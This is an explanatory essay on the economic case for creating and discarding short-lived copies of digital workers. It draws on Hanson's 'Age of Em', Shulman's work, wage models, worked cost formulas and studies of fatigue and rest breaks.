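# Economic incentives to create and discard copies of digital workers

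## What disposable copies are and who forecasts them

An employer can copy a worker that runs as software much like a file. The employer could start a fresh copy for each job and end it when the job is over, rather than keep one worker running from day to day. A small literature dating back to the 1990s, largely by the economist Robin Hanson, holds that competitive markets would make these short-lived copies the usual kind of worker. Most of it concerns software copies of human brains, which nobody has built, but much of the reasoning also applies to any worker whose state an operator can save and run again.

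Hanson's standard illustration, described in the talk *The Age of Em*, is a plumber who exists only as software and remembers working just two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day, once the plumber is rested and ready for work, a thousand copies are made. Each copy does one two-hour plumbing job, and only one of the thousand continues to the next day. That copy remembers a life of leisure, although the thousand copies together spent nearly all their running time at work.

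### Terms

An emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is software that reproduces how a particular person's brain works closely enough to do that person's work. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described emulation to Horgan as a kind of porting. To move an old program to a new computer, a programmer can either study it and write a new program that behaves the same way, or write an emulator that runs the old program unchanged. Writing the emulator doesn't require understanding the program. Emulating a brain would require a very fine scan, a good model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a lot of cheap parallel computing.

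Hanson sets aside the question of whether an em would feel anything, and the answer would not change an employer's costs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2016), it is more likely that future machines will do human-like tasks without any true consciousness, but the social analysis is still worth having.

A copyable worker is any digital worker, whether an emulation or another AI, whose state an operator can duplicate and run again. New copies start from a saved state called the template. All the copies that descend from one original mind form a lineage, which Hanson calls a "clan". A short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", exists for one task or one working day and then ends or retires. An end-of-day copy is a short-lived copy that works the whole day and stops when the day ends. A lasting worker continues from one working day to the next and keeps its memories.

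The plumber's thousand copies belong to one lineage, in which 999 are short-lived and one turns out to be the lasting worker. The template is the rested plumber's state that morning, so it changes daily, and tomorrow's will remember one of today's jobs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) adapts Hanson's idea to a surgeon whose state a hospital saves after one good night's sleep. When the surgeon tires, the hospital lets the current operation finish, deletes the copy and starts another from the same saved state, indefinitely. No copy lasts, so the surgeon loses the memory of every operation, whereas the plumber keeps the memory of one job in every thousand. Losing every operation is tolerable only if tomorrow's patients require nothing learned from today's.

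### Deleted, stored or slowed

Writers on this subject often say that a copy "ends" without specifying whether it is deleted, stored or retired. Deletion erases the copy's state, including whatever it has learned since it split off, though the template and the rest of the lineage remain. Storage halts the copy but keeps the file, so someone can restart it later. Retirement keeps the copy running slowly, which costs less. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would therefore cost about a thousandth as much per hour of clock time as one running at human speed.

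Hanson's wording varies among these outcomes. In his overview of the book, most ems are temporary copies deleted after a short task, while in his summary of the chapter on work, short-lived copies are "retired or ended" by the close of the day. In an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he said that they last a few hours "before they end or retire". Computational Complexity's account of the book gives them a working life of perhaps a few minutes and then a long, slow, low-power retirement. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, treats erasure, archiving and slow retirement as separate possibilities, which is the better practice. The claim that most workers will be short-lived copies concerns how long a copy works. It does not imply that operators will delete most workers, because an employer can recover nearly all of the hardware by erasing,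 archiving or slowly retiring a copy.

### The forecasts in order

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains into computers before they could write human-level AI from scratch. He imagined an "upload" (his word then for an emulation) who practises contract law and is offered money for a copy of herself. She might accept if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, even if it started out in debt for its own hardware. A few lawyers who reasoned this way would be enough to lower the wage towards the least that any of them would accept.

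Late in Hanson's 1994 essay, the end of a copy comes up as a business risk. Some copies would be gambles that would probably run out of money and face what Hanson called eviction from their brains and bodies. Many people would refuse such a gamble. Others would regard the loss as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expected selection to favour them. In this scenario copies end because they go bankrupt, and nobody plans a copy's end before starting it. The essay does contain an early form of the template idea. Hanson wrote that minds might lose the ability to learn after centuries of experience, and that investment in training might then go only into backups saved before some critical age.

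*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how operators might run copies that they plan from the start to delete. Carl Shulman wrote it as a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He notes that people's output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep. An operator could save an emulation's state at regular intervals and find the moment of peak productivity. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it as soon as the task was done, freeing the computing power for another fresh copy. If a job took longer than the peak would last because the worker had to read up on it first, the operator could save a new state after the reading and start copies from that. Shulman wrote that this might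 raise productivity "severalfold" on short tasks, such as those that take less than an hour.

Shulman described two further uses for deletion. An operator could train thousands of copies in different ways, make the best performer the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Deleting copies after a brief run would also leave them no time to drift away from the loyalties that their employer had tested in the template. His larger thesis was that lineages willing to work on these terms, which he called superorganisms, would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive. He also applied this thesis beyond emulations. The abstract of his January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, starts from intelligent software in general that can substitute for human workers.

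Although the plumber example was his, Hanson had reservations about brief copies in his reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He objected that innovation may suffer badly if a single central em permits only brief copies of itself. Copies adapt to their different tasks, but there may be no easy way to combine those adaptations in one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist would have been. He also thought that Shulman asked for more devotion than the arrangement needs, because an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy stops living when it can no longer pay to continue.

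The fullest version is Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, published in 2016 and revised in 2018. Its main claims are that short-lived copies will do most em work and that many of their tasks will take about an hour as the em experiences it. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, that hour passes in 3.6 seconds.

In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson uses research on fatigue to explain why a copy might be ended after an hour. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so a worker needs roughly a tenth of the day for breaks and should not go much more than an hour or two without one. A copy that stops when its first break is due never has to take it. This does not show that work comes in hour-long pieces, but Hanson expects employers to design tasks to fit.

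Hanson's claim about the share of work is also easy to confuse with his claim, in the overview, that most ems are temporary. Suppose a lasting worker works twelve hours a day and each day makes one copy that works for an hour. After 300 days there have been 300 short-lived copies and one lasting worker, but the copies have done only a thirteenth of the work. Counting the ems that existed over a period therefore makes the forecast look stronger than it is. The share of hours worked is a fairer test, and Hanson's claim about em work is about that share.

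Some of the uses Hanson lists do not depend on copies being cheap. Short-lived copies could do counselling, auditing and police work in which the client wants the worker to forget. In the talk, he imagines a president who has secret reasons for a war. A citizen's copy and the president's copy go into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains everything. The only output is a single bit indicating whether the citizen's copy was persuaded. The citizen learns whether someone who was the same person a moment ago found the reasons good. For this purpose, deleting a copy is very different from storing it, because a stored copy still holds the secret. People also resent colleagues who do not remember what they told them, so Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members work together and then end or retire together.

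Shulman and Hanson developed one line of argument while reading each other's work, so these texts are not independent predictions. Shulman's paper cites Hanson's 1994 essay, including the comparison with a night out that nobody remembers, and Hanson had replied to Shulman in print.

### What *The Age of Em* assumes

The book assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive, with many buyers and sellers and little regulation. In the talk, Hanson describes such an economy as a world where no one is in charge. The book also treats emulated minds as black boxes. Operators can turn them on and off, copy them, erase them and run them fast or slow, but they can make only a limited set of tweaks to a mind and cannot combine one copy's memories with another's. Hanson mentions merging minds only as a variation on his main scenario.

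The conclusion depends heavily on that last restriction. If the plumber could wake each morning with the memories of all thousand jobs, ending 999 copies would throw away very little, and the trade-off between a rested worker and an experienced one would mostly disappear. The argument also uses competition to get from "this would be cheaper" to "this will happen", a step that Slate Star Codex calls dangerous for a forecaster. The review compares it with the engineer John Watkins's 1900 prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, presumably because they were inefficient.

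Hanson also assumed that ordinary AI software would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived. Instead, the copyable workers in commercial use today are language-model agents, and no one has emulated a human brain. Each of Hanson's premises needs to be rechecked before anyone applies his conclusion to these agents.

Hanson does not recommend any of this. He says in the talk that he is describing what the world would be like "if we did the least to avoid it", and he told Klein that he was "not advocating for this world". That disclaimer fits the practice of ending copies better than it fits emulation as a whole, because he argued against delaying the technology in his 1994 essay, and his policy advice in the book includes speeding up research on models of brain cells. Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations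 if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. Those figures are for the book as a whole, and he gives no separate probability for short-lived copies.

### What a judge of the forecast has to settle

The analysis starts with the wage, because an employer whose workers cost little more than their hardware will care about every idle hour, while one with large margins may not. The wage and the hardware price are then used to estimate how much a fresh copy saves over a worker who must sleep and take time off. That saving has to be weighed against the value of what the lasting worker would have learned, which is estimated task by task. The last question is whether deleting a copy that has finished its work is cheaper than storing it or letting it run slowly.

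Prices alone will not determine whether employers use disposable copies if the workers refuse. The outcome also depends on which minds would agree to be copied on these terms, whether a market would find enough of them, who owns a copy, and what the law may forbid. Language-model agents provide evidence on the actual costs of starting, running and ending a worker, and on how much of what it learned survives elsewhere. Human labour markets offer another check, since employers in some trades, though not all, have long hired by the day and treated workers as replaceable. The remaining questions are how much the answer changes if copying costs more than Hanson supposed or if minds can merge after all, and how much of the forecast the evidence then supports.

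## Why competition pushes the pay of copyable workers towards hardware cost

Suppose that running a copyable worker costs $1 an hour and one employer finds a way to halve this. If competition has already pushed the price of the worker's labour down to $1.01 an hour, that employer can undercut its rivals by almost half, and they must do the same or close. If customers still pay $20 an hour, the same change saves only 2.5% of the price. A firm could ignore a saving of that size for years, or give it up for slightly better work. Short-lived copies save machine hours, so the forecast depends first on how close pay comes to the cost of hardware.

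### The lawyer's lowest price

The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay will agree to a copy that starts in debt for its hardware if its wages leave it a life worth living after repayments. Hanson first assumes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, then adds her feelings about copies. She may like the company, which lowers the minimum income at which she will agree to a copy, and she may dislike the competition for work, which raises it. She keeps agreeing as long as the expected wage is above that minimum.

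Suppose the going wage for three such lawyers is $50 an hour, and loan repayments for each copy are $2 an hour. The first lawyer will make copies only if each has at least $20 an hour left after repayments, while the second requires $8 and the third $3. All three make copies and the wage falls. The first lawyer stops copying when it reaches $22 and the second stops at $10. Copies of the third lawyer go on multiplying until the wage reaches $5, whatever the average lawyer thinks of copying. By then they do nearly all the legal work.

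The wage falls from $10 to $5 only if the third lawyer's copies each decide for themselves how many more copies to make, or if a second lineage has an equally low minimum. If the third lawyer's lineage decided as a unit, it would stop once the other two had dropped out and the wage was just under $10, because each further copy would lower the pay of the existing ones. Hanson dealt with this in a footnote by requiring enough willing lawyers that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high.

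Hanson described two points at which wages could stop falling. At the first, almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making. At the second, any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output by more than it saved. He expected wages to fall past the first point eventually, since copying multiplies whichever minds will accept less. In another footnote, he specifies that he means wages per unit of output, not per hour. A lineage whose copies draft more contracts per hour of hardware time can therefore charge less per contract without making its copies poorer.

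### The wage formula

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided the wage for any type of job into three parts:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium for a second competitor

The hardware cost covers renting and running the computer. The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

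Suppose that training a digital patent lawyer costs $1,000,000, each copy works for 2,000 hours, and hardware costs $1 an hour. With 100 copies, training costs $10,000 per copy, or $5 per hour of work, so the hourly wage must be at least $6 to cover both costs. With 1,000,000 copies, training costs $1 per copy, or a twentieth of a cent per hour, so the wage can fall to barely more than $1.

The training cost per hour of work depends more on the total hours worked than on the number of copies. If a million copies work for one hour each, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour, which doubles it. A lineage that relies on short-lived copies therefore has to make a great many of them before training adds little to the hourly cost.

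The formula has a third part because a lineage cannot recover its training costs by leaving the market. If two equally good lineages have each spent $1,000,000 on training, each gains by undercutting the other until the price covers only hardware, and neither recovers its investment. A second lineage that foresees this will stay out unless it expects to charge more than hardware cost. In a narrow trade that needs only a few hundred copies, one lineage may be the only supplier and charge just less than would tempt a second to enter. In a trade that needs millions of copies, a premium of a few cents an hour could be enough to attract a rival.

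### How close is close?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities, so pay could still be up to about four times that cost. He expects this to happen by the time operators have scanned about 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs and have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to make to their minds. In a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, he also assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

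The same passage predicts that most extra pay for talent would disappear. Employers pay gifted lawyers more today partly because there are few of them, but copying would make the best lawyer as plentiful as any other worker. Differences in training costs would remain.

Hanson's factor-of-four estimate allows a wide range of wages. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor considered whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and interpreted Hanson as hinting at 50%. Suppose that using short-lived copies halves hardware cost and leaves the rest of the wage unchanged. This saves almost half the wage if wages are 1% above hardware cost, a third if they are 50% above, and an eighth if they are four times hardware cost. If wages are four times hardware cost, a lasting worker is better value if what it remembers makes it 15% more productive per hour. If wages are 50% above hardware cost,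 it has to be more than 50% more productive. Hanson's estimate includes both wage levels, so it doesn't by itself show that short-lived copies would be more economical.

### From helping workers to replacing them

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, and wages have mostly risen. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard growth model to show how the same process could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In the model's simplest version, output Y is

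Y = A (H + U)^α K^β M^γ

where A is the level of technology, H is human labour, U is labour by machines able to substitute for humans, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input contributes.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machines of type U. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise in proportion to output per person. As computers get cheaper, a machine that can do a person's job eventually earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price. From then on investors buy both kinds, and the wage equals the yearly cost of owning the machine:

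wage = (interest rate + yearly rate of decline in computer prices) × price of the machine

The formula includes the rate of price decline because a buyer's machine loses value as cheaper models appear. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. At an interest rate of 10%, a $100,000 machine that replaces one worker must earn about $45,000 a year. Two years later, the same machine costs $50,000, and the wage for that work is about $22,000 a year for anyone who does it.

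In Hanson's model, with exponents and growth rates he calls conservative, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace labour and by 45% a year afterwards. Pay per worker can fall during such a boom because the number of machine workers grows faster than output. People can still get richer if they own a steady share of the capital.

A more gradual version of the model ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and computers take over the jobs one by one. Each job done well makes the others more valuable, so people in the remaining jobs gain from automation elsewhere until few of those jobs are left. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. But Hanson allows that human wages can go on rising with the economy if customers keep paying for services because a human provides them.

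The model assumes that producers can instantly make enough machine workers to meet demand. This amounts to assuming that copying is cheap, so the result shows what follows from that assumption but isn't evidence for it.

### Wages under full automation

More recent work by economists also ties wages to computing, but economists agree less on whether wages would fall. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares three eras by which input was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and people multiplied until their labour earned only subsistence. In the industrial era, labour became scarce, and pay rose about twenty-fold. In the third era, machines would be perfect substitutes for people because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, and equally capable robots. Korinek sees no reason why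 labour would keep its special position.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. This is what those resources would earn in their best other use, which can be far more than they cost to make. In the model, output becomes linear in computing and labour, so each extra unit of computing adds as much output as the last. A wage tied to computing could therefore hold its value, even as growth in computing shrinks labour's share of total income towards zero.

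In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) gives more weight to inputs that investment cannot expand. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which shrinks if workers multiply while factories, land or energy do not. For example, if a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6%, ten times as many workers using the same capital would each earn about 40% of the old wage. If capital also grows tenfold, wages hold steady unless production also depends on a fixed input such as land, in which case they fall.

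Barnett thinks that faster invention could outweigh this downward pressure on wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, wages would drift down towards the energy cost of running an AGI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they do within 100.

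Those odds concern what a human can buy with a wage. An employer deciding whether to keep a copy running compares the price of its work with the price of its hardware, and the two can be close whether both are high or both are low. So even if human wages stay high, as Restrepo's model allows, employers could face as much pressure to save machine hours as they would if wages collapsed.

### Scarce chips and energy

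A shortage of hardware limits the number of copies that can run, but it raises the rent on chips rather than keeping workers' pay above hardware cost. Suppose there are only enough chips for a million copyable workers, an hour of their work is worth $30 to customers, and an hour of hardware costs $1 to supply. Employers will bid for the chips until the rent is nearly $30 an hour. Pay is still close to hardware cost, but employers now pay nearly thirty times as much for hardware, and the owners of the chips collect the difference.

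Each hour that a worker runs without working then wastes nearly $30 instead of $1. A firm that owns its chips loses the same amount, because it could have rented them out for that hour. An energy shortage also makes idle hours more expensive, and Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. A shortage of either chips or energy therefore gives firms more reason to cut machine hours.

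### Lineages that limit their own copying

A lineage, or family of copies, could keep its price up by making fewer copies. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected some lineages to decide centrally how many copies to make, and to sell their labour well above the cost of one more copy, as software companies do with programs. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback edition of his book, he argues that a lineage needs some of this markup to survive, because lineages whose members undercut each other never recover the cost of training and marketing. A lineage could prevent this by paying for the training and taking a share of every copy's wages by contract.

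How much more the best lineage could charge depends on how productive the second best is. Hanson estimates that the best of 10 billion people at a given task would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. Using the spread of wages today, he puts the best at just over 3% more productive than the second and 5% more productive than the third. If the best lineage charged over 3% more than the second best, its customers would switch.

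Hanson expresses the margin as free time. On a 70-hour week, the best lineage could take about 20 more minutes of leisure a day than the second best. If those two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second best 10. He considers these figures too low, partly because talent and wealth at the top are probably more spread out than his calculation assumes. With gaps of about 10%, like those between the five richest people, the best lineage could take roughly an extra hour a day.

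If wages are 50% above hardware cost, a rival that halves its hardware bill saves a third of its wage bill, so even a 10% margin would not pay for keeping lasting workers. An agreement to resist this pressure would have to include nearly every lineage that could learn the job, and each member would profit by secretly selling more copies. Without a law to enforce such agreements, I expect them to be rare in large trades and more durable in small ones, where training costs already keep most rivals out.

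### A single owner

Monopoly weakens the pressure much more. Suppose one company owns the only copyable lawyer good enough to replace a human who charges $50 an hour. The company can charge $49 an hour while its hardware costs $2 an hour. Halving the hardware cost raises its profit from $47 an hour to $48, about 2%. Over a billion hours that adds up to a billion dollars, so the company still has a reason to cut the cost, but no rival will drive it out of business if it doesn't.

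Higher quality is also worth more when margins are wide. If a lasting worker produced 4% more per hour and customers paid in proportion, the extra output would be worth about $1.96 an hour, nearly twice the saving on hardware. At competitive prices near $2, it would be worth 8 cents. A monopolist might therefore keep experienced copies that a competitive firm would end, but only until a second company offers a comparable worker.

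### Reputation

Clients who cannot judge a worker's skill in advance may pay more for a good record. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this in AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill. Clients cannot see an agent's skill, only a public reputation based on past performance. The platform assigns jobs by scoring each bid on reputation and price, with some randomness, and limits how many jobs one agent can do at once.

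In the main experiments, an agent's score is its reputation to the power 0.6, divided by its price (as a share of the client's budget) to the power 0.4. Leaving randomness aside, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 can charge about 84% more than one with 0.6 and still get the same score. This premium is far larger than the 3% Hanson allows for being the best.

Reputation can also concentrate work in the hands of a few agents. When agents could take many jobs at once and all jobs needed the same skill, a single agent could dominate the market. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of skill to 0.24 with 64, because agents could build separate reputations in different niches.

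Price still mattered when eight language models competed. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share, 15%, with winning bids averaging 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 took 14.2% with winning bids averaging 74%, so a model could also succeed without deep discounts. Publishing the previous round's winning prices lowered average winning bids late in the simulation from 71% of budget to 61%. Agents also tended to train less, although that effect varied with how the reputation system worked.

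Agents in the simulation undercut each other, but because it leaves out the cost of computing, it cannot show how close to hardware cost their bids would fall. It also leaves out collusion. Chiu and colleagues suggest that if clients could check quality cheaply and perfectly, reputation would become redundant and agents would compete on price alone. Reputation should therefore protect margins better in legal advice, where mistakes may take years to appear, than in software that a client can test on delivery.

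A wide margin based on reputation weakens the pressure to cut costs, as a monopoly does, but it doesn't necessarily encourage owners to keep workers for long. Hanson suggested in 1994 that large numbers of standardised workers might have a special advantage in building a reputation. If clients trust the lineage, its owner can end any one copy without losing that trust. The owner has a reason to keep a particular copy only if clients want the one they have worked with before.

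## How much a fresh copy saves

A digital lawyer who works for twelve hours, then relaxes and sleeps for twelve, needs hardware for all 24. Clients pay only for the work, so the price of each hour of work must also cover an hour of rest. A copy that starts rested, works all day and then stops uses hardware only while it works. In the chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the saving from such copies at "a factor of two or three", though the copies lose the chance to learn from their tasks. A short calculation gives the same range, using a formula that illustrates the argument but is not Hanson's own.

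### The cost formula

Let c be the hardware cost, the price of running one mind for an hour. Let r be the rest ratio, the number of hours a lasting worker has to run without working for each hour it works. Then

cost of a lasting worker per hour of work = c(1 + r)

A short-lived copy never rests, but starting and briefing it costs something. If this startup cost is k and the copy works for h hours before it ends, then

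cost of a short-lived copy per hour of work = c + k/h

A fresh copy is cheaper than a lasting worker when its startup cost per hour of work, k/h, is less than the cost of the lasting worker's rest per hour of work, cr.

When starting a copy costs almost nothing, a lasting worker costs 1 + r times as much as a copy, where r is the rest ratio, or hours of rest per hour of work. Copies therefore save a factor of two for someone who works twelve hours in every 24 (r = 1), and a factor of three for someone who works eight (r = 2).

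Hanson gives both figures, but his other assumptions favour the lower one. He expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it), which gives a factor of two. An ordinary eight-hour human working day gives a factor of three. Taking weekends off raises this to 4.2, since a 40-hour week leaves 128 hours of rest. The 70-hour week that Hanson used to compare lineages in *Boost For Being Best* gives 2.4.

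In the Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) also expected ems to work more and sleep less than people do. An em that slept eight hours and worked sixteen would have a rest ratio of 0.5, and replacing it with fresh copies would cut costs by a third. An employer would therefore save less by replacing a lasting em that rests less.

The formula uses hours as the em experiences them. In the same talk, Hanson suggests running ems faster during their leisure, so that an em could take a whole day off and return to work in two minutes. This would shorten the wait for its colleagues but save its employer nothing, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Twelve hours of rest at 360 times the usual speed take two minutes and cost as much as twelve hours at the usual speed.

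The operator can pause a worker who has nothing to do, and a paused mind needs storage but no processor. The rest ratio should therefore include sleep, breaks and whatever leisure keeps the worker productive, but not time spent waiting for customers, which makes up much of the day in a quiet shop.

### The shortest task worth a copy

The same condition means that starting a copy makes sense only if the task's length, h, is more than k/(cr). If hardware costs $1 an hour, the break-even lengths are as follows.

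| Startup cost per copy | Lasting worker works 12 hours a day (r = 1) | Lasting worker works 8 hours a day (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 10 cents | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| $1 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| $10 | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The employer only breaks even on tasks of these lengths and gets most of the saving only on much longer ones. With a startup cost of 10 cents and a rest ratio of 1, a copy that works for an hour costs $1.10, compared with $2 for an hour of work from the lasting worker. With a startup cost of $1, a one-hour copy saves nothing, but a copy that works for twelve hours costs $1.08 an hour.

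Startup costs therefore matter more when copies work for less time. A copy made for one of Hanson's hour-long tasks saves money only if it costs little to start, but a copy discarded after a twelve-hour day could cost up to $12 to start before a lasting worker with the same hours became cheaper.

If startup consists of a copy reading its instructions for ten minutes, a rise in the price of computing raises the costs of reading and rest in the same proportion, so the break-even job length stays the same. If people do the briefing, more expensive hardware makes a fresh copy worthwhile for shorter jobs. For example, if a client spends $5 worth of time explaining each job and the rest ratio is 1, a job has to last more than five hours to justify a copy when hardware costs $1 an hour, but only more than ten minutes when it costs $30 an hour.

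How much a fresh copy saves also depends heavily on how many copies can share a briefing, as with training. If a plumber spends ten hours studying a new type of boiler and a thousand copies start from that state, the studying works out to 36 seconds of hardware time per copy. Each copy still has to learn the address, the fault and the customer's complaints separately, because these are different for each one.

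### The plumber's hours

Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working two hours a day. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber work for two hours each, or 2,000 hours in total. Only one copy continues to the next day, so only one needs to run for the other 22 hours to rest. Work therefore takes up 2,000 of the 2,022 hours run, or 98.9%.

In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson says the plumber is objectively working "over 99% of the time", which is slightly too high if the survivor's whole day counts. He may have meant waking hours, since leaving out eight hours of sleep gives 2,000 hours out of 2,014, or 99.3%. In the 2012 version of the example, he said only that the plumber spends "a very large fraction of his life working".

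The number of copies matters far more than whether sleep counts. A plumber who worked two hours a day and made no copies would need twelve hours of hardware for each hour of work. If 11 copies, including the survivor, each did a two-hour job every day, they would work 22 hours in total and the survivor would rest for 22. An hour of plumbing would then cost $2, the same as for one lasting worker on a twelve-hour day. With 100 copies the cost falls to $1.11, and with 1,000 it falls to $1.01. The arrangement would not suit a plumber with five customers a day, because the cost of the survivor's 22 hours off would be spread over only five copies.

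These figures assume that starting a copy is free. If starting and briefing each copy costs 10 cents, starting a thousand copies a day costs $100, while the survivor's time off costs $22. An operator with that many copies would gain more from cheaper briefings than from making the survivor work longer.

### Copying the most productive state

So far an hour of work has counted the same whether the worker is fresh or tired. Shulman proposes starting every short task from a worker's most productive saved state, which adds a second source of savings.

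Saving often enough would probably be affordable. Hanson expects ems to be able to save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, or 144 saved states in a twelve-hour day. The state from the worker's most productive hour may not be the best, because that hour may simply have brought an easy job. A careful operator would start several copies from each state and give them all the same test. Ten one-hour trials from each of 144 states would use 1,440 hours of hardware time. If the winning state then did a million hours of work, the search would add about 0.14% to the cost.

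For jobs that begin with a lot of reading, Shulman suggested saving a new state once the reading is done. Say a lawyer has to read a file for six hours before drafting twenty clauses, each of which takes an hour. A lasting worker on a twelve-hour day would use 52 hours of hardware, half of them for rest. If the lawyer read the file once and twenty copies then drafted one clause each, the job would use 26 hours of hardware. If every copy had to read the whole file first, it would use 140.

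A snapshot taken after six hours of reading would capture a tired lawyer, however. The operator could let the lawyer sleep for eight hours before saving the state, so that all twenty copies would start rested. This would bring the total to 34 hours of hardware time, still well below 52.

Shulman described his "severalfold" gain on short tasks as a one-time multiplier of output and expected more from repeated improvements in training. Part of that gain is the same factor of two or three that Hanson estimated, because one of Shulman's reasons for it is that people do not work while asleep. Multiplying the two estimates would count that factor twice.

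The remaining savings must come from the difference between a worker's best and average output during working hours. If "severalfold" means at least three, and the lasting worker already works twelve hours a day, the copied state has to be 50% more productive than that worker's average. If the lasting worker works eight hours a day, cutting out rest alone triples output.

### What studies of tired people show

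Shulman cites three human studies as evidence that people's productivity varies "dramatically". In the first, a laboratory experiment on sleep, researchers split 48 healthy adults into four groups. Three groups were allowed four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and the fourth went three nights without any sleep. People allowed four or six hours got steadily worse on every cognitive task, and by the end they did as badly as people who had missed up to two whole nights. They hardly noticed the decline, and their ratings of their own sleepiness rose little after the first days.

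If an employer set a rest ratio that cut a lasting worker's sleep to six hours, the worker would cost less and report feeling nearly normal, but the damage would build up over days. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes a similar experiment with 66 volunteers. Those allowed three hours in bed reacted more slowly, and their lapses of attention increased steadily throughout the week.

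But neither result shows much about how a rested person's output varies during the day. In the experiment that Shulman cites, lapses grew almost in proportion to the time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, and a lasting worker who sleeps for eight hours stays close to that limit. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* provides more direct evidence. Its control group slept for about seven and a half hours, and their performance was largely stable over the next 16 hours awake. If ems resemble this group, a copy of the morning state would do only slightly better than the same worker in the afternoon, at least on laboratory tests of attention and memory.

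The saving also depends on who is copied. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that people differ in how badly sleep loss affects them, and that this difference behaves like a stable trait. A lineage that copes unusually well with little sleep would have a lower rest ratio, so using short-lived copies of it would save less. If a mind never tired, using short-lived copies of it would save nothing on rest.

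In Shulman's second study, *Frequent short rest breaks from computer work* (1997), Henning, Jacques and colleagues prompted computer operators at two workplaces to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour, on top of their usual breaks. They took output figures from company records. Productivity did not improve at the larger site, which had 73 operators, but it improved at the smaller site, which had 19, when the breaks included stretching exercises. The operators took only about half the extra breaks, and the researchers did not assign them to groups at random. The study's design scores 1 out of 10 in a database of clinical trials. Even if the result is accurate, a gain among 19 people at one site, which may have come from the stretching, is weak evidence that fatigue has a large effect.

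Other studies of breaks suggest gains of a few percent. *Extra screen breaks are healthy and productive*, a summary by the British trade union federation TUC, describes a US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) experiment on 51 data-entry clerks. The clerks spent four weeks with two 15-minute breaks a day and four weeks with four extra five-minute breaks a day. They typed faster with the extra breaks, so they produced as much despite working 20 minutes less each day. If they had eight-hour days, that is about 5% more output per minute at the keyboard. NIOSH's *Strategic Rest Breaks Reduce VDT Discomforts Without Impairing Productivity* (2000) reports an earlier study of 42 tax-office operators, which found less discomfort with extra breaks and no loss of output.

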